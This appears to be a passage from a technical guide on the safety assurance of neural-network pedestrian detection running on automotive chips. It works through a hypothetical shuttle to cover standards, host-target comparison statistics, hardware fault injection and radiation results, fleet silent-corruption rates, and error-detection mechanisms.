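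The responsible committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the next meeting on 7 December. Earlier target dates have passed, so a developer should not build a schedule around the new one. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the date for a first public version. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave a target of June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

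According to the presentation, the first edition will also be limited to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, at DAL C or below, and it will not cover information security. The shuttle's ASIL C target has the same rank as DAL B, which is stricter than DAL C, so its team could use methods from the standard but could not cite the standard as sufficient.

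In the presentation, supporting hardware, including graphics processors, is "treated as random hardware". If that means counting only random failures, it misses the differences described above, because a chip that rounds differently from the host does so every time. EASA is more cautious. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, it explains that existing hardware guidance does not account for some features of GPUs and other AI accelerators, and that GPUs will need their own guidance.

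Until the standard appears, that concept paper is the more practical checklist. EASA expects applicants to:

- verify that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the properties the network had after training
- list the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the implemented network, and assess the effect of each
- measure the implemented network's performance on the test data
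- test it with noisy inputs and in adverse conditions
- test it on the target platform, and then within its subsystem, connected to the real sensors.

The second task is unnecessary if the applicant verifies all the network's properties on the target itself, which is a good reason to verify them there. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to more highly automated systems and is open for comment until 12 August.

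Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different worry, that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. Comparing host and target directly should give both regulators useful evidence, since it tests the product and documents a step in the process.

### How many images are enough

The simplest protection against differences in precision is to run every available image on the target. Ashmore and Sharp include the training images as well as the test images. Training images are as suitable as any others for checking whether two machines agree, even though a network tends to do well on images it has already seen.

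The invented shuttle's team has a million labelled images. The SoC processes 20 a second and can run the whole set in just under 14 hours, so the team has no reason to take a sample. Comparing host and target doesn't require labels, so the team can also record a month of ordinary journeys in a shuttle with a safety driver and run all of those images on both machines.

If there are too many images to run, or if each run needs a heated chamber, the team has to choose a sample. Ashmore and Sharp suggest borrowing from the design of computer experiments, where researchers spread a limited number of runs across the range of possible inputs. The shuttle's sample might cover every combination of light, weather, distance and crowd size, with extra images whose scores are close to 0.5. Such a sample is good for finding disagreements, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur in service,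 because the team has deliberately chosen unusual images. The team needs a second sample, drawn at random from ordinary journeys, to estimate that rate.

Suppose host and target produce the same list for all 10,000 frames in the random sample. The true rate of disagreement, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no disagreement in 10,000 independent frames is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. The shuttle processes 72,000 frames an hour, so there could still be up to about 22 disagreements an hour.

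The upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of frames. To show that disagreements average less than one an hour, the team needs about 216,000 frames without a disagreement. To show less than one in 1,000 hours, it needs 216 million, which would take one SoC 125 days to process.

Whether 22 wrong lists an hour is acceptable depends on how they are spread. An isolated wrong list lasts 50 ms, in which the shuttle travels 0.28 m at top speed, and the next frame corrects it. But disagreements between host and target tend to recur when the scene is the same. If a pedestrian's coat produces a score that the target rounds below 0.5, the next frame will probably do the same. Twenty-two wrong lists in a row last 1.1 seconds, in which the shuttle travels 6.1 m at top speed.

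The same clustering weakens the calculation. Ten thousand consecutive frames make up just over eight minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they count for far fewer than 10,000 independent ones. The team should draw its frames from many journeys, days and places, and use the number of separate scenes to calculate the bound.

### Four kinds of input

A random sample of journeys provides little evidence about images that rarely or never occur in them. Ashmore and Sharp distinguish four sets of inputs, or domains, and call for a separate argument about how well the tests cover each one.

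The largest domain contains every input the network can accept. If the shuttle's network takes pictures of 640 by 384 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, the number of possible pictures has about 1.8 million digits. The team cannot test a meaningful share of them, so it has to argue from how widely the tests are spread. A suitable hardware test uses all-black and all-white pictures, checkerboards, random noise, and pictures that a search program has adjusted to make the totals in each layer as high as possible. The team then checks that the accelerator caps those totals exactly as the host does.

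Operational inputs are the ones the shuttle should expect in service. For these, the team can list situations, such as a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk, and check that the tests include each one. To test the hardware, the team should record raw data from the camera's sensor, send it through the whole processing path on the target, and compare the detections with those from the host's version of the path. Stored image files are not enough because they bypass the SoC's image signal processor and perhaps its resizing routine, either of which can change the picture.

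The team finds a third kind of input by studying how the parts that supply the network with data can fail, above all the camera and its link. The team can, for example, cut the link halfway through a frame or send a completely black picture. If the software divides each picture's brightness values by their contrast, a black picture gives 0 divided by 0, which floating-point hardware stores as a value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is above or below 0.5 comes out false, so a program that keeps scores of at least 0.5 discards it, while one that discards scores below 0.5 keeps it. With some options, compilers treat these two versions as interchangeable, so the same source code can behave in opposite ways on host and target.

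The last domain consists of inputs from an attacker, and coverage depends on understanding which attacks are possible. The obvious attack on the hardware exploits differences between the host's and the target's outputs. To look for one, the team can start with pictures of pedestrians who score just above 0.5 on the host and use a search program to alter their clothing a little at a time, lowering the score on the target but not on the host. If the program finds a pattern that makes the target miss a pedestrian, an attacker might find it too, and no accuracy test on the host would have revealed it.

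### Testing every chip

All of these results come from the few boards the team tested on its benches, but passengers will depend on other chips. Manufacturing imperfections make chips of the same design vary, and Ashmore and Sharp warn that these imperfections can cause timing violations, in which a signal reaches the next circuit too late for the clock tick and the circuit stores a wrong value. A chip with almost no timing margin may work correctly on a cool bench and miscalculate on a hot day.

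Testing a few chips gives very little evidence about the rest. Suppose the team tests three randomly chosen chips and all are good. If 63% of the maker's chips were bad, each chip would have a 37% chance of being good, and all three would be good about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper bound on the share of bad chips is therefore 63%. To bring it below 1%, the team would have to test 299 chips and find them all good. The invented operator needs only 40 shuttles, so testing every chip is cheaper than testing a sample that large, and more informative.

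The test for each unit can be short because it does not have to establish the network's accuracy again. The team selects 2,000 varied images and stores a reference board's outputs for them. Each new chip processes the same images in 100 seconds, then processes them again at the highest and lowest permitted temperatures with the supply voltage at its minimum. The team also logs the time per image and the power drawn, because a chip that runs hotter than the others may slow down and use up the 9 ms timing margin.

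Here the team can require the chips' outputs to match bit for bit, because chips with the same design, software and settings should produce identical results once the order of addition is fixed. If a hot chip gets a few bits wrong while processing one image, the team should reject the chip even if the list of pedestrians is unchanged, because the same fault may later cause a more serious error. The test can still miss a defect that only rare values trigger, and a chip that passes can become defective in service.

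## Measuring how often hardware faults corrupt the output

The shuttle's team also needs to know how often hardware faults occur in service and what share of them corrupt the list of pedestrians. If the chip suffered 2,000 bit flips in a billion hours and 3% of them corrupted the list (both figures are invented), that would be 60 corrupting flips in a billion hours. Most experiments measure only the share, but particle-beam tests and the records of large data centres also give evidence about the rate.

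### From one flipped bit to a missed pedestrian

The shuttle's network stores its weights as 8-bit integers, in steps of 0.01. Suppose a particle hits the memory and flips the bit worth 64 in a weight of 0.03, changing the stored value from 3 to 67. The accelerator multiplies this value by an input of 5, so the sum is 320 too high.

A hardware fault that corrupts a sum inside a neural network often has no effect on the output. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so if the correct sum was −500 and the chip gets −180, the next layer receives zero either way and the error is masked. If the correct sum was positive, the error can reach later layers and may lower a pedestrian's score from 0.81 to 0.78, which leaves the pedestrian on the list of detections. Another pedestrian, who should have scored 0.52, may drop to 0.47 and be left off the list. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and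 colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, call an unreported error "tolerable" if every detection survives and "critical" if any detection changes.

A bit flip can also stop the program. If it alters an address instead of a weight, the program may try to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and the operating system shuts it down. This failure is easier for the shuttle to handle, because a simple timer can detect that results have stopped.

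### Why some flips do more harm

The position of the bit matters most in floating-point numbers. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives an enormous number in the 32-bit format but only 32,768 in the 16-bit format, which has a shorter exponent. The shuttle's 8-bit format stores 0.5 as 50, and the worst single flip turns it into −78, which represents −0.78.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers prevents a bit flip from producing an enormous weight, but it makes a random flip more likely to do noticeable damage. In a 32-bit floating-point number, 23 bits hold the fraction, and flipping one of them changes the number by at most half. In an 8-bit integer weight of 3, flipping any one of six bits changes the weight by more than its own size. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point against protection schemes that rely on most flips being small.

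In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li and colleagues used simulations to show that flips in the high exponent bits of weights cause disproportionately large changes in the output. This account of their results comes from *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026). The finding still holds, but later work has changed our understanding of how a fault alters a number.

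In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 51% had become zero. Another 48% were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits flipped, and fewer than 40% of this group had only one wrong bit. The exponent bits flipped least often. Infinities and "not a number" values made up the remaining 1%, so a program that checks only for those would miss almost all of the wrong values.

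How much of the output a fault corrupts depends largely on which circuit it affects. A fault in the circuits that distribute work often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's multiprocessors, mostly by leaving zeros where results should have been. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values. Zeros are dangerous in a pedestrian detector because a list of zero scores would be read as an empty road. They appeared because the test programs had cleared the memory beforehand. In a vehicle that reuses its memory without clearing it, the same fault might leave the previous image's results in place.

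The layer where a fault occurs affects both how much of the image it disturbs and how likely later layers are to mask it. A weight in the first layer may be used for every pixel, up to 245,760 times for the shuttle's 640 by 384 picture, so one flipped bit can disturb the whole image. However, any later layer may mask the error. A wrong number in the last layer disturbs less of the picture, but it goes almost directly into a score, so there is little chance of masking it.

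### What each kind of experiment can reach

The team can cause faults on purpose at several levels, or learn from faults that occurred naturally. Each method leaves out something important.

| Method | What it reaches in an off-the-shelf chip | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in software | Weights and other values that a program can read and change | Schedulers, controllers and other hidden circuits; the natural rate of faults |
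| Injection in the circuit description | Any gate or storage cell, but only for someone who has the maker's design files | Long runs of complete programs; the natural rate of faults |
| Particle beam | Everything in the path of the beam, including hidden circuits | Where each fault began; wear and manufacturing defects |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Hidden circuits near the coil | The natural rate of faults; which circuit the pulse disturbed |
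| Fleet records | Real defects during real work | Errors that nobody checks for; chips and programs unlike the fleet's |

Software injection is the cheapest method. The shuttle's team could write a program that flips one bit in a stored weight, runs the network on some images, restores the weight and starts again. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a tool called NVBitFI can also change the result of a single instruction. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used it to inject 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in pictures. They also put GPUs running the same network in a neutron beam, where the rate of missed objects was 8.66 times as high as with single flipped bits in software.

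A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and a particle that hits the circuit that controls a group can corrupt all 32 results at once. Injecting this pattern in software, instead of single-bit flips, brought the results very close to those from the beam. The comparison is weakened because the software runs used only images on which the beam had already caused critical errors. Even so, a team that injects only single-bit flips should expect to underestimate the danger.

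### Faults in the circuit description

Tedeschi and colleagues had the complete design of NEureka, an open research accelerator for neural networks, so they could simulate a fault in any of its gates. They injected 100,000 brief faults for each type of layer. The accelerator stored a wrong result in 6.5% of the runs with one type of layer and 7.6% with another that used more of the arithmetic hardware. Most of the other faults had no effect.

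The results show that a damaged controller usually finished with a wrong output instead of hanging, so a timer that only detects hangs would miss most of these failures. For example, a corrupted counter reached its end too early and the accelerator skipped part of the work.

These percentages apply to one layer, and an error in that layer may not cause the system to miss a pedestrian. In *SafeGen*, Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that engineers overstate the risk when they count every fault that reaches the edge of a circuit block as dangerous. They tested their grading method on a motor controller, so their results don't provide a correction factor for a neural network.

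Tung and colleagues used more than three million hours of simulator time for their GPU. They recorded about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 cases in which the chip reported an error or hung, so nearly half of the visible effects came without warning. Neither number gives the share of all faults that do harm, because the researchers had first removed faults that their test programs could not reach, and those programs were short series of additions and multiplications rather than complete networks.

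The shuttle's team cannot repeat either experiment on a closed chip, but it can ask the maker whether the failure analysis in the safety documents is based on simulations like these, and which programs they used.

### Particle beams

Testers can use a neutron beam to reach a chip's hidden circuits without having its design files. The beams that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used deliver about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre each second, compared with about 13 per hour at sea level. An hour in the beam therefore exposes a chip to as many neutrons as roughly 110,000 years at sea level.

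The tests ran for at least 24 hours with each network on two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the K40 and the V100. Up to 61% of the silent errors were critical. Error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let a memory repair a flipped bit, cut the total error rate by up to a factor of ten. It did not reduce critical errors from circuits without ECC, so a datasheet listing ECC is weaker evidence of protection than it seems.

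*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of hardware closer to the shuttle's. The off-the-shelf SoC ran Linux on its processor cores and a neural-network accelerator in its programmable logic, with external memory that had no ECC. The network, ResNet-20, repeatedly classified ten small images while protons hit the board. Nobody can count the individual hits inside the chip, but the researchers delivered about 43 billion protons per square centimetre while the program was running. They recorded two silent corruptions and seven interruptions, which took anything from a program restart to a power cycle to fix.

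In the worse of the two, the network classified 61 pictures correctly and then classified the next 39 as "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The results kept arriving every 23 or 24 ms. The program reported no error, a memory test just before the run had passed, and the power readings looked normal. The wrong results stopped only because the experiment reloaded the accelerator after every 100 pictures. On the shuttle, 39 wrong lists would last almost two seconds, during which the shuttle would travel 10.8 m at top speed.

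Two silent errors are too few for a reliable rate, and there may have been more. The researchers have the individual answers for only 62 of the 92 blocks of pictures, and they lost the most records at the beam energies where the silent errors occurred. They also cannot say which part was at fault. All nine events happened with a wide beam that covered the external memory as well as the SoC, but the wide-beam runs came last, when the board had already absorbed radiation.

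Beam tests can reveal faults that simulations leave out. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), two of six four-hour runs ended with a sudden, large loss of accuracy. These losses may have come from faults outside the memory that the matching simulation covered.

### Pulses on an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

Beam time is expensive, so Kučerák and colleagues instead tried a small coil that sends a short magnetic pulse into the chip. They tested the Neural Compute Stick 2, an AI accelerator that plugs into a USB port. Intel does not publish the chip's layout, and users cannot read its internal state, so it is a good stand-in for the closed chips that most developers buy.

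After about 16,000 exploratory trials, the researchers chose one spot where pulses often had an effect. They then ran 1,536 trials there with three image networks. In each trial they loaded the network, sent one pulse and had the stick classify 512 pictures. The pulse came either one second before the stick started work, while it was idle, or one second after.

| Network and time of pulse | Accuracy within 1 point of normal | Changed by 1 to 50 points | Collapsed until reload | Device stopped |
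|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, working | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, working | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, working | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Each row adds up to 256 trials. The fourth column is alarming because in 18% to 31% of the trials, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there for every later picture, while the stick kept returning answers as usual. Reloading the network fixed the problem every time.

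The idle trials matter for the shuttle because its start-up check compares the network's fingerprint only once, before the vehicle moves. A disturbance a minute later could damage the loaded network, and the fingerprint would not be checked again until the next start. Checking for absurd values would catch only some of these cases. In 12 of the 22 collapses for which the researchers recorded the full output, the values had hit the limits of the number format and the stick gave the same answer for every picture. In the other 10, the values stayed in their normal range.

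The 18% to 31% is the chance of a collapse after a strong pulse at a sensitive spot, so it cannot predict how many collapses an ordinary stick would have in a year. The researchers tested only one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses to rule out other causes. They expect the types of failure to carry over to other disturbances better than the percentages do.

### How an average hides the dangerous error

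Kučerák and colleagues counted a trial as unchanged if accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, which allows about five extra mistakes in 512 pictures. That is a sensible way to sort trials in a laboratory, but for the shuttle, one of those five pictures might show a child in the road. Accuracy also stays the same if a fault corrects five mistakes and causes five new ones.

Averaging over many faults hides even more. Suppose the shuttle's network detects 95% of pedestrians, and the team injects 10,000 faults. If 9,990 of them have no effect and ten make the network miss every pedestrian, the average detection rate falls only to 94.9%. Any of those ten faults would leave the shuttle unable to detect pedestrians until the network was reloaded, but a manager reading the average would conclude that the network tolerates faults very well.

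In the beam test by Memon and colleagues, 42 of the 6,200 recorded answers were wrong, so the network was 99.3% correct under heavy radiation. However, 39 of the 42 wrong answers were consecutive.

The team should therefore compare each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same images and record which pedestrians disappeared, how close they were, and for how many consecutive images. It should report the worst cases as well as the average, and count consecutive wrong lists caused by one fault as a single event, recording how long it lasted. Counting the 39 birds as independent errors would overstate the fault's frequency by a factor of 39 and greatly understate the severity of each occurrence.

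### How many faults to inject

No team can try every fault. A network with ten million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits to flip, and each flip could affect any image. Fortunately, the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible faults. To estimate a proportion p to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the team needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.01²

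injections. The formula gives its largest value when p is 0.5, which makes n = 9,604. About 9,600 random injections are therefore enough whatever the true proportion turns out to be. If the team already knows that p is near 7%, as for NEureka's layers, about 2,500 will do.

The precision of the published rates depends on the number of trials. With 100,000 injections into NEureka, a rate of 7% is precise to within about 0.16 percentage points. ResNet-50 collapsed in 31% of trials, but there were only 256 pulses, so that rate is uncertain by almost six points either way. ResNet-18 collapsed in 24% of the corresponding trials, and a difference of seven points between samples of that size could easily be due to chance. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that developers could choose a network partly for its resistance to faults, but these two results are weak support for preferring one ResNet to the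 other.

One percentage point is also too coarse for rare, serious outcomes. If one fault in 1,000 makes the network miss a nearby pedestrian, an estimate of "0.1%, give or take one point" is useless. Pinning that rate down to between 0.08% and 0.12% takes about 96,000 injections. (If none of the injections causes a miss, the bound from the comparison of host and target applies.)

The formula also assumes that the team picks the bit, the moment and the image at random for each injection. If the team injects all 9,600 faults while showing the network the same image of an empty road, it learns nothing about missed pedestrians. A larger sample also doesn't correct the error from injecting the wrong kind of fault. With a million single-bit flips, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues would have obtained a very precise estimate that was still far below the beam test result.

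### What large fleets have found

Injecting faults shows what happens after a fault occurs, but measuring how often faults occur on their own requires observing a great many chips. In 2021, Google's *Cores That Don't Count* and Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* drew attention to the problem in ordinary processors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found about one affected machine in 1,000. ZenML's *LLMOps database* contrasts a similar figure with one fault per million devices from cosmic rays, but it gives no time period for either, so the two numbers don't show how much more often defects cause errors than cosmic rays do.

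*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite having passed the manufacturer's tests. The industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 in a million corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across the 11 platforms listed. AI accelerators known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours.

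Two studies from the Chinese technology company ByteDance followed in 2026. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations on GPUs as they trained large language models. In 35 million GPU-hours, they found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which caused a visible failure. The true number of incidents may be higher, because the monitor checked only a sample of some calculations to save time. All the detected incidents came from lasting defects that caused repeated errors on the same GPU. The vendor's diagnostic tests detected faults in only two of eight machines known to be faulty. Those eight were hard cases because they had already passed a strict screening, but a vehicle maker would also have let them through.

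*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 23 defective GPUs, whose errors depended on the input values and the circuit used. Four GPUs were tested on matrix multiplication in several number formats. All four gave correct results with 16-bit numbers on the tensor cores, but two failed with 8-bit integers, the format the shuttle uses. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

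### How far data-centre rates apply to a vehicle

Taken at face value, Google's figure of 1,000 in a million gives the operator of 40 shuttles a 4% chance of owning at least one chip that silently corrupts data. ByteDance's figure, also taken at face value, works out at one incident in 1.9 million GPU-hours. If each shuttle ran for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would have one incident in about 16 years.

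That average is misleading because the errors would be concentrated in the shuttles with defective chips. Most shuttles would never have an error. At Google's median rate, a shuttle with a defective chip would produce a wrong output two or three times a year.

Several differences make a vehicle's true rate hard to predict. The shuttle's SoC is smaller than a data-centre GPU and does less work, which should lower the rate if heavy use damages chips. But it is exposed to cold, heat and vibration, and it stays in service far longer than the periods these studies cover. The maker may test automotive chips more thoroughly, but only the maker has the figures. The fleets were mostly training language models with floating-point numbers, so an 8-bit pedestrian detector may trigger different defects.

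The researchers also disagree about the cause, which matters more for a vehicle than for a server. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which appear only after a period of use, and don't expect old age to be the cause. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear. In their fleet, a quarter of the defects showed up before the GPUs went into service, and 40% only after about a year. Longer testing before delivery would remove many of the bad chips if manufacturing defects are the cause, but if wear is the cause, a shuttle that passes every test when new could still develop the problem in its fifth year. The team can't tell which applies to its chip, so it should plan for both.

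The biggest difference may be that, after the first error, a data-centre operator can run the same calculation on another GPU and take the suspect machine out of service. The shuttle has only one SoC, so there is nothing identical to compare it with. The shuttle's operator could rerun the 2,000 stored test images every night, but at 100 seconds per run, that is only ten hours of testing a year. If a defect causes an error once in 1,100 hours, a year of these tests has about a 1% chance of catching it.

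## Detecting errors and reaching a safe state

The shuttle has no second chip to compare results against, so it needs checks inside its SoC or external equipment that can detect a bad result. A check is useful only if it leaves the shuttle enough time to stop, so the team first works out how much time is available.

### The time available

In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the harm it could cause. This interval is often a matter of milliseconds, according to *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Detection time runs from the fault to the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm to the safe state.

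Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of the hypothetical shuttle, just as a fault starts to make the network miss people. The brakes take 0.2 s to engage, during which the shuttle travels 1.1 m. It then needs another 5.1 m to stop, slowing at 3 m/s². The brake command must therefore arrive before the shuttle has travelled 1.7 m, which takes about 310 ms. Sending an alarm to the brake controller takes 20 ms, so detection can take at most 290 ms, or fewer than six images.

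The team calculates with distances because the times alone are misleading. The shuttle's reaction time is about 2.1 s, and at constant speed it would reach the pedestrian in 1.4 s. It can still stop in time because it slows down on the way.

### Error-correcting memory and duplicated cores

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each piece of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single flipped bit makes a unique combination of checks fail, so the circuit can identify the bit and flip it back. In the design by Tedeschi and colleagues, every 32 bits of data have 7 check bits, which makes the memory about 22% larger. The code repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but may miss three. A circuit called a scrubber therefore reads through the memory regularly and repairs single flips before more occur in the same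 piece of data.

ECC does not detect a wrong sum calculated by the accelerator, because the memory stores the wrong number with matching check bits. The shuttle's team should also ask the maker which memories have ECC, since external memory, caches and the accelerator's buffers may differ.

Chip makers often protect processor cores with lockstep. Two cores execute the same instructions, sometimes a few clock cycles apart, and a comparator checks their outputs in every cycle. Andreasyan and colleagues describe one such core, the Andes D45-SE, which received an ASIL D certificate in 2025. Lockstep catches a fault in one core as soon as the fault affects the compared outputs, but it misses design bugs, which both cores share, and wrong inputs, which both cores process in the same way.

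Duplicating an accelerator costs more because the accelerator takes up so much of the chip. Zhang and colleagues report slowdowns of 20% to 132% for duplicated hardware and 10% to 70% for software that repeats instructions.

### Safe-NEureka's two modes

Safe-NEureka, the protected version of the NEureka accelerator, duplicates calculations only when a task needs it. Its 16 processing elements form two halves. In the fast mode, the halves calculate different parts of a layer's output. In the redundant mode, they calculate the same part one clock cycle apart, so a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. A comparator checks the two results bit by bit before the accelerator writes them to memory. If they differ, the accelerator repeats that part. For the simplest layers, the repeat takes 90 clock cycles, or 0.18 microseconds.

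The controller that directs both halves is small but critical, so the chip has three copies of it and takes a majority vote. ECC protects data travelling to and from memory.

In simulations with 100,000 brief faults for each type of layer, the redundant mode cut the share of wrong results from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting and ECC circuits. The protection made the accelerator 15% larger. The redundant mode reduced throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, while the fast mode was about 5% slower than the unprotected design on a typical layer.

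Both halves receive the same weights, so a weight that is already wrong would produce two identical wrong results. A permanent defect could make the halves disagree at every attempt. The accelerator would then keep repeating the work, and a watchdog would have to end the loop.

The invented shuttle could not simply switch to such a mode. Layers took 70% to 90% longer in the redundant mode, which would increase the accelerator's share of the work from 30 ms to between 51 and 57 ms, and that share alone would exceed the 50 ms limit.

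### Self-tests at start-up and in service

Before the shuttle moves, its SoC can run tests that would be too disruptive on the road, such as writing over its memory and reading it back. It can also test the safety mechanisms, for example by giving a lockstep comparator two different values and checking that it raises an alarm. However, start-up tests cannot find a defect that appears during the journey.

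*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a test that runs whenever an accelerator loads new weights. The accelerator multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds the products down each column. If a column holds the weights 3, −1 and 5 and every input is 1, the total should be 7. The test adds a stored −7 and checks that the result is zero. Three more tests check for stuck bits that the first test misses and for faults in the circuits that select inputs.

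In simulations with three image networks, the four tests detected about 94% of permanent stuck-bit faults and took four clock cycles for each set of weights. They can miss a brief disturbance between tests, and only the chip's designer can build them in.

The buyer of a closed chip can do something similar in software. The shuttle's team could use every fourth image slot for a stored picture and compare the network's output with the known answer. If damage occurs just after one test, the next begins up to 200 ms later and takes at most 41 ms, so detection takes up to 241 ms, within the 290 ms limit. This test would probably have caught the 39 false "birds" in the proton-beam experiment, because the wrong answers persisted from one picture to the next.

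Running the test means losing a quarter of the camera images, so the team would have to change its timing claim. The test also cannot detect an error that affects only one camera image.

### A checksum on a matrix product

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify a whole product cheaply. Let the input matrix A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check has three steps:

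1. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply A by these sums, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Add up each row of C, which also gives 41 and 93.

Suppose a fault flips the bit worth 64 in the last entry of C, turning 50 into 114. The row check then shows that the second row adds up to 157 instead of 93, an error of 64. The column check shows that the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72. The wrong entry must be in the second row and second column, and subtracting 64 restores it.

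Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while the row check takes a million multiplications and about three million additions. The check misses errors that cancel within a row and mistakes outside the multiplication, such as a wrongly resized picture. It also misses a corrupted weight if the chip adds up the weights after the corruption. The team can catch such corruption by calculating the sums on its workstation and storing them.

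Integer totals agree exactly unless something is wrong, but rounding makes the two sets of floating-point totals differ slightly even on a working chip, so the check needs a tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured these differences on an NVIDIA T4 GPU using bfloat16 and set the tolerance to allow one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent, or 76%, against a target of 90% set in advance. It caught none of the errors in 600 tests that flipped the lowest bits of the fraction.

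Even one false alarm per million matrix multiplications may be too many. If the shuttle used this format and multiplied 50 matrices per image, it would have a false alarm about every 17 minutes, so it would have to repeat the multiplication before braking.

Real defects can be harder to detect than injected bit flips. Khosla cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which checksums with 32-bit numbers missed the corruption on 14 of 15 defective machines, probably because the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

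Checksums work better when designers build them into the hardware. Zhang and colleagues studied accelerators in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, a format that makes ordinary checksums raise many false alarms. They therefore applied the checksum only to the integer part, calculated each exponent twice and duplicated the small converters. Their design detected at least 98% of faults and slowed the accelerator by 3.55% on average. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports that a new checksum for attention, the central operation in many recent networks, covered 92.5% of errors with an average overhead of 10.5%, while a traditional checksum covered 48%.

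A buyer may not be able to add any of this. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that the matrix routines for training large models are mostly in vendors' closed libraries, which fault-tolerance software cannot modify. The shuttle's accelerator might output only its final 8-bit numbers, not the 32-bit totals that the check needs. Before ordering the chip, the team should confirm with the maker that the check can be added.

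### Range checks, repeated runs and watchdogs

For a range check, the team records the smallest and largest values in each layer during fault-free tests. In service, the software looks for values outside this range. The check takes little time and works well against the enormous numbers that exponent flips produce. It misses any wrong value within the range, including false zeros, and it is less useful for the shuttle's 8-bit integers.

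Some systems replace impossible values with a limit or with zero. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that a limit below the largest value seen in training can change the network's behaviour even without a fault. Replacing a value with zero could also erase the evidence of a pedestrian. The shuttle should therefore treat an impossible value as an alarm instead of quietly replacing it.

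Running the network twice on each image and comparing the results needs no special hardware. Each run takes up to 41 ms, so two take up to 82 ms, and the shuttle could process only ten images a second instead of 20. The comparison exposes a brief disturbance during one run, but not a corrupted weight or a permanently defective multiplier, because both runs would give the same wrong answer.

A simple watchdog is cheap but detects only that a chip has stopped. A better version sends the processor a small calculation and checks the answer. This shows that the processor can still calculate, but it doesn't test the accelerator.

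### Testing the safety island

On many chips, the safety island acts on the alarms from these mechanisms. If a single fault disables both the main cores and the island, nothing on the chip can respond.

Ashmore and Sharp treat the island's independence as a special case of interference analysis, and expect buyers not to get full details of its design. The shuttle's team can still list everything the island might share with the rest of the chip, including clocks, power, reset signals, memory, interconnect, firmware and the silicon's temperature. For each one, the team can ask the maker what happens to the island if the shared part fails.

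It then causes failures on a test bench, as Ashmore and Sharp recommend:

| Induced failure | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Stop the clock of the main cores | The island notices the missing signals and commands a stop |
| Lower the main supply voltage below its limit | The island keeps running and commands a stop |
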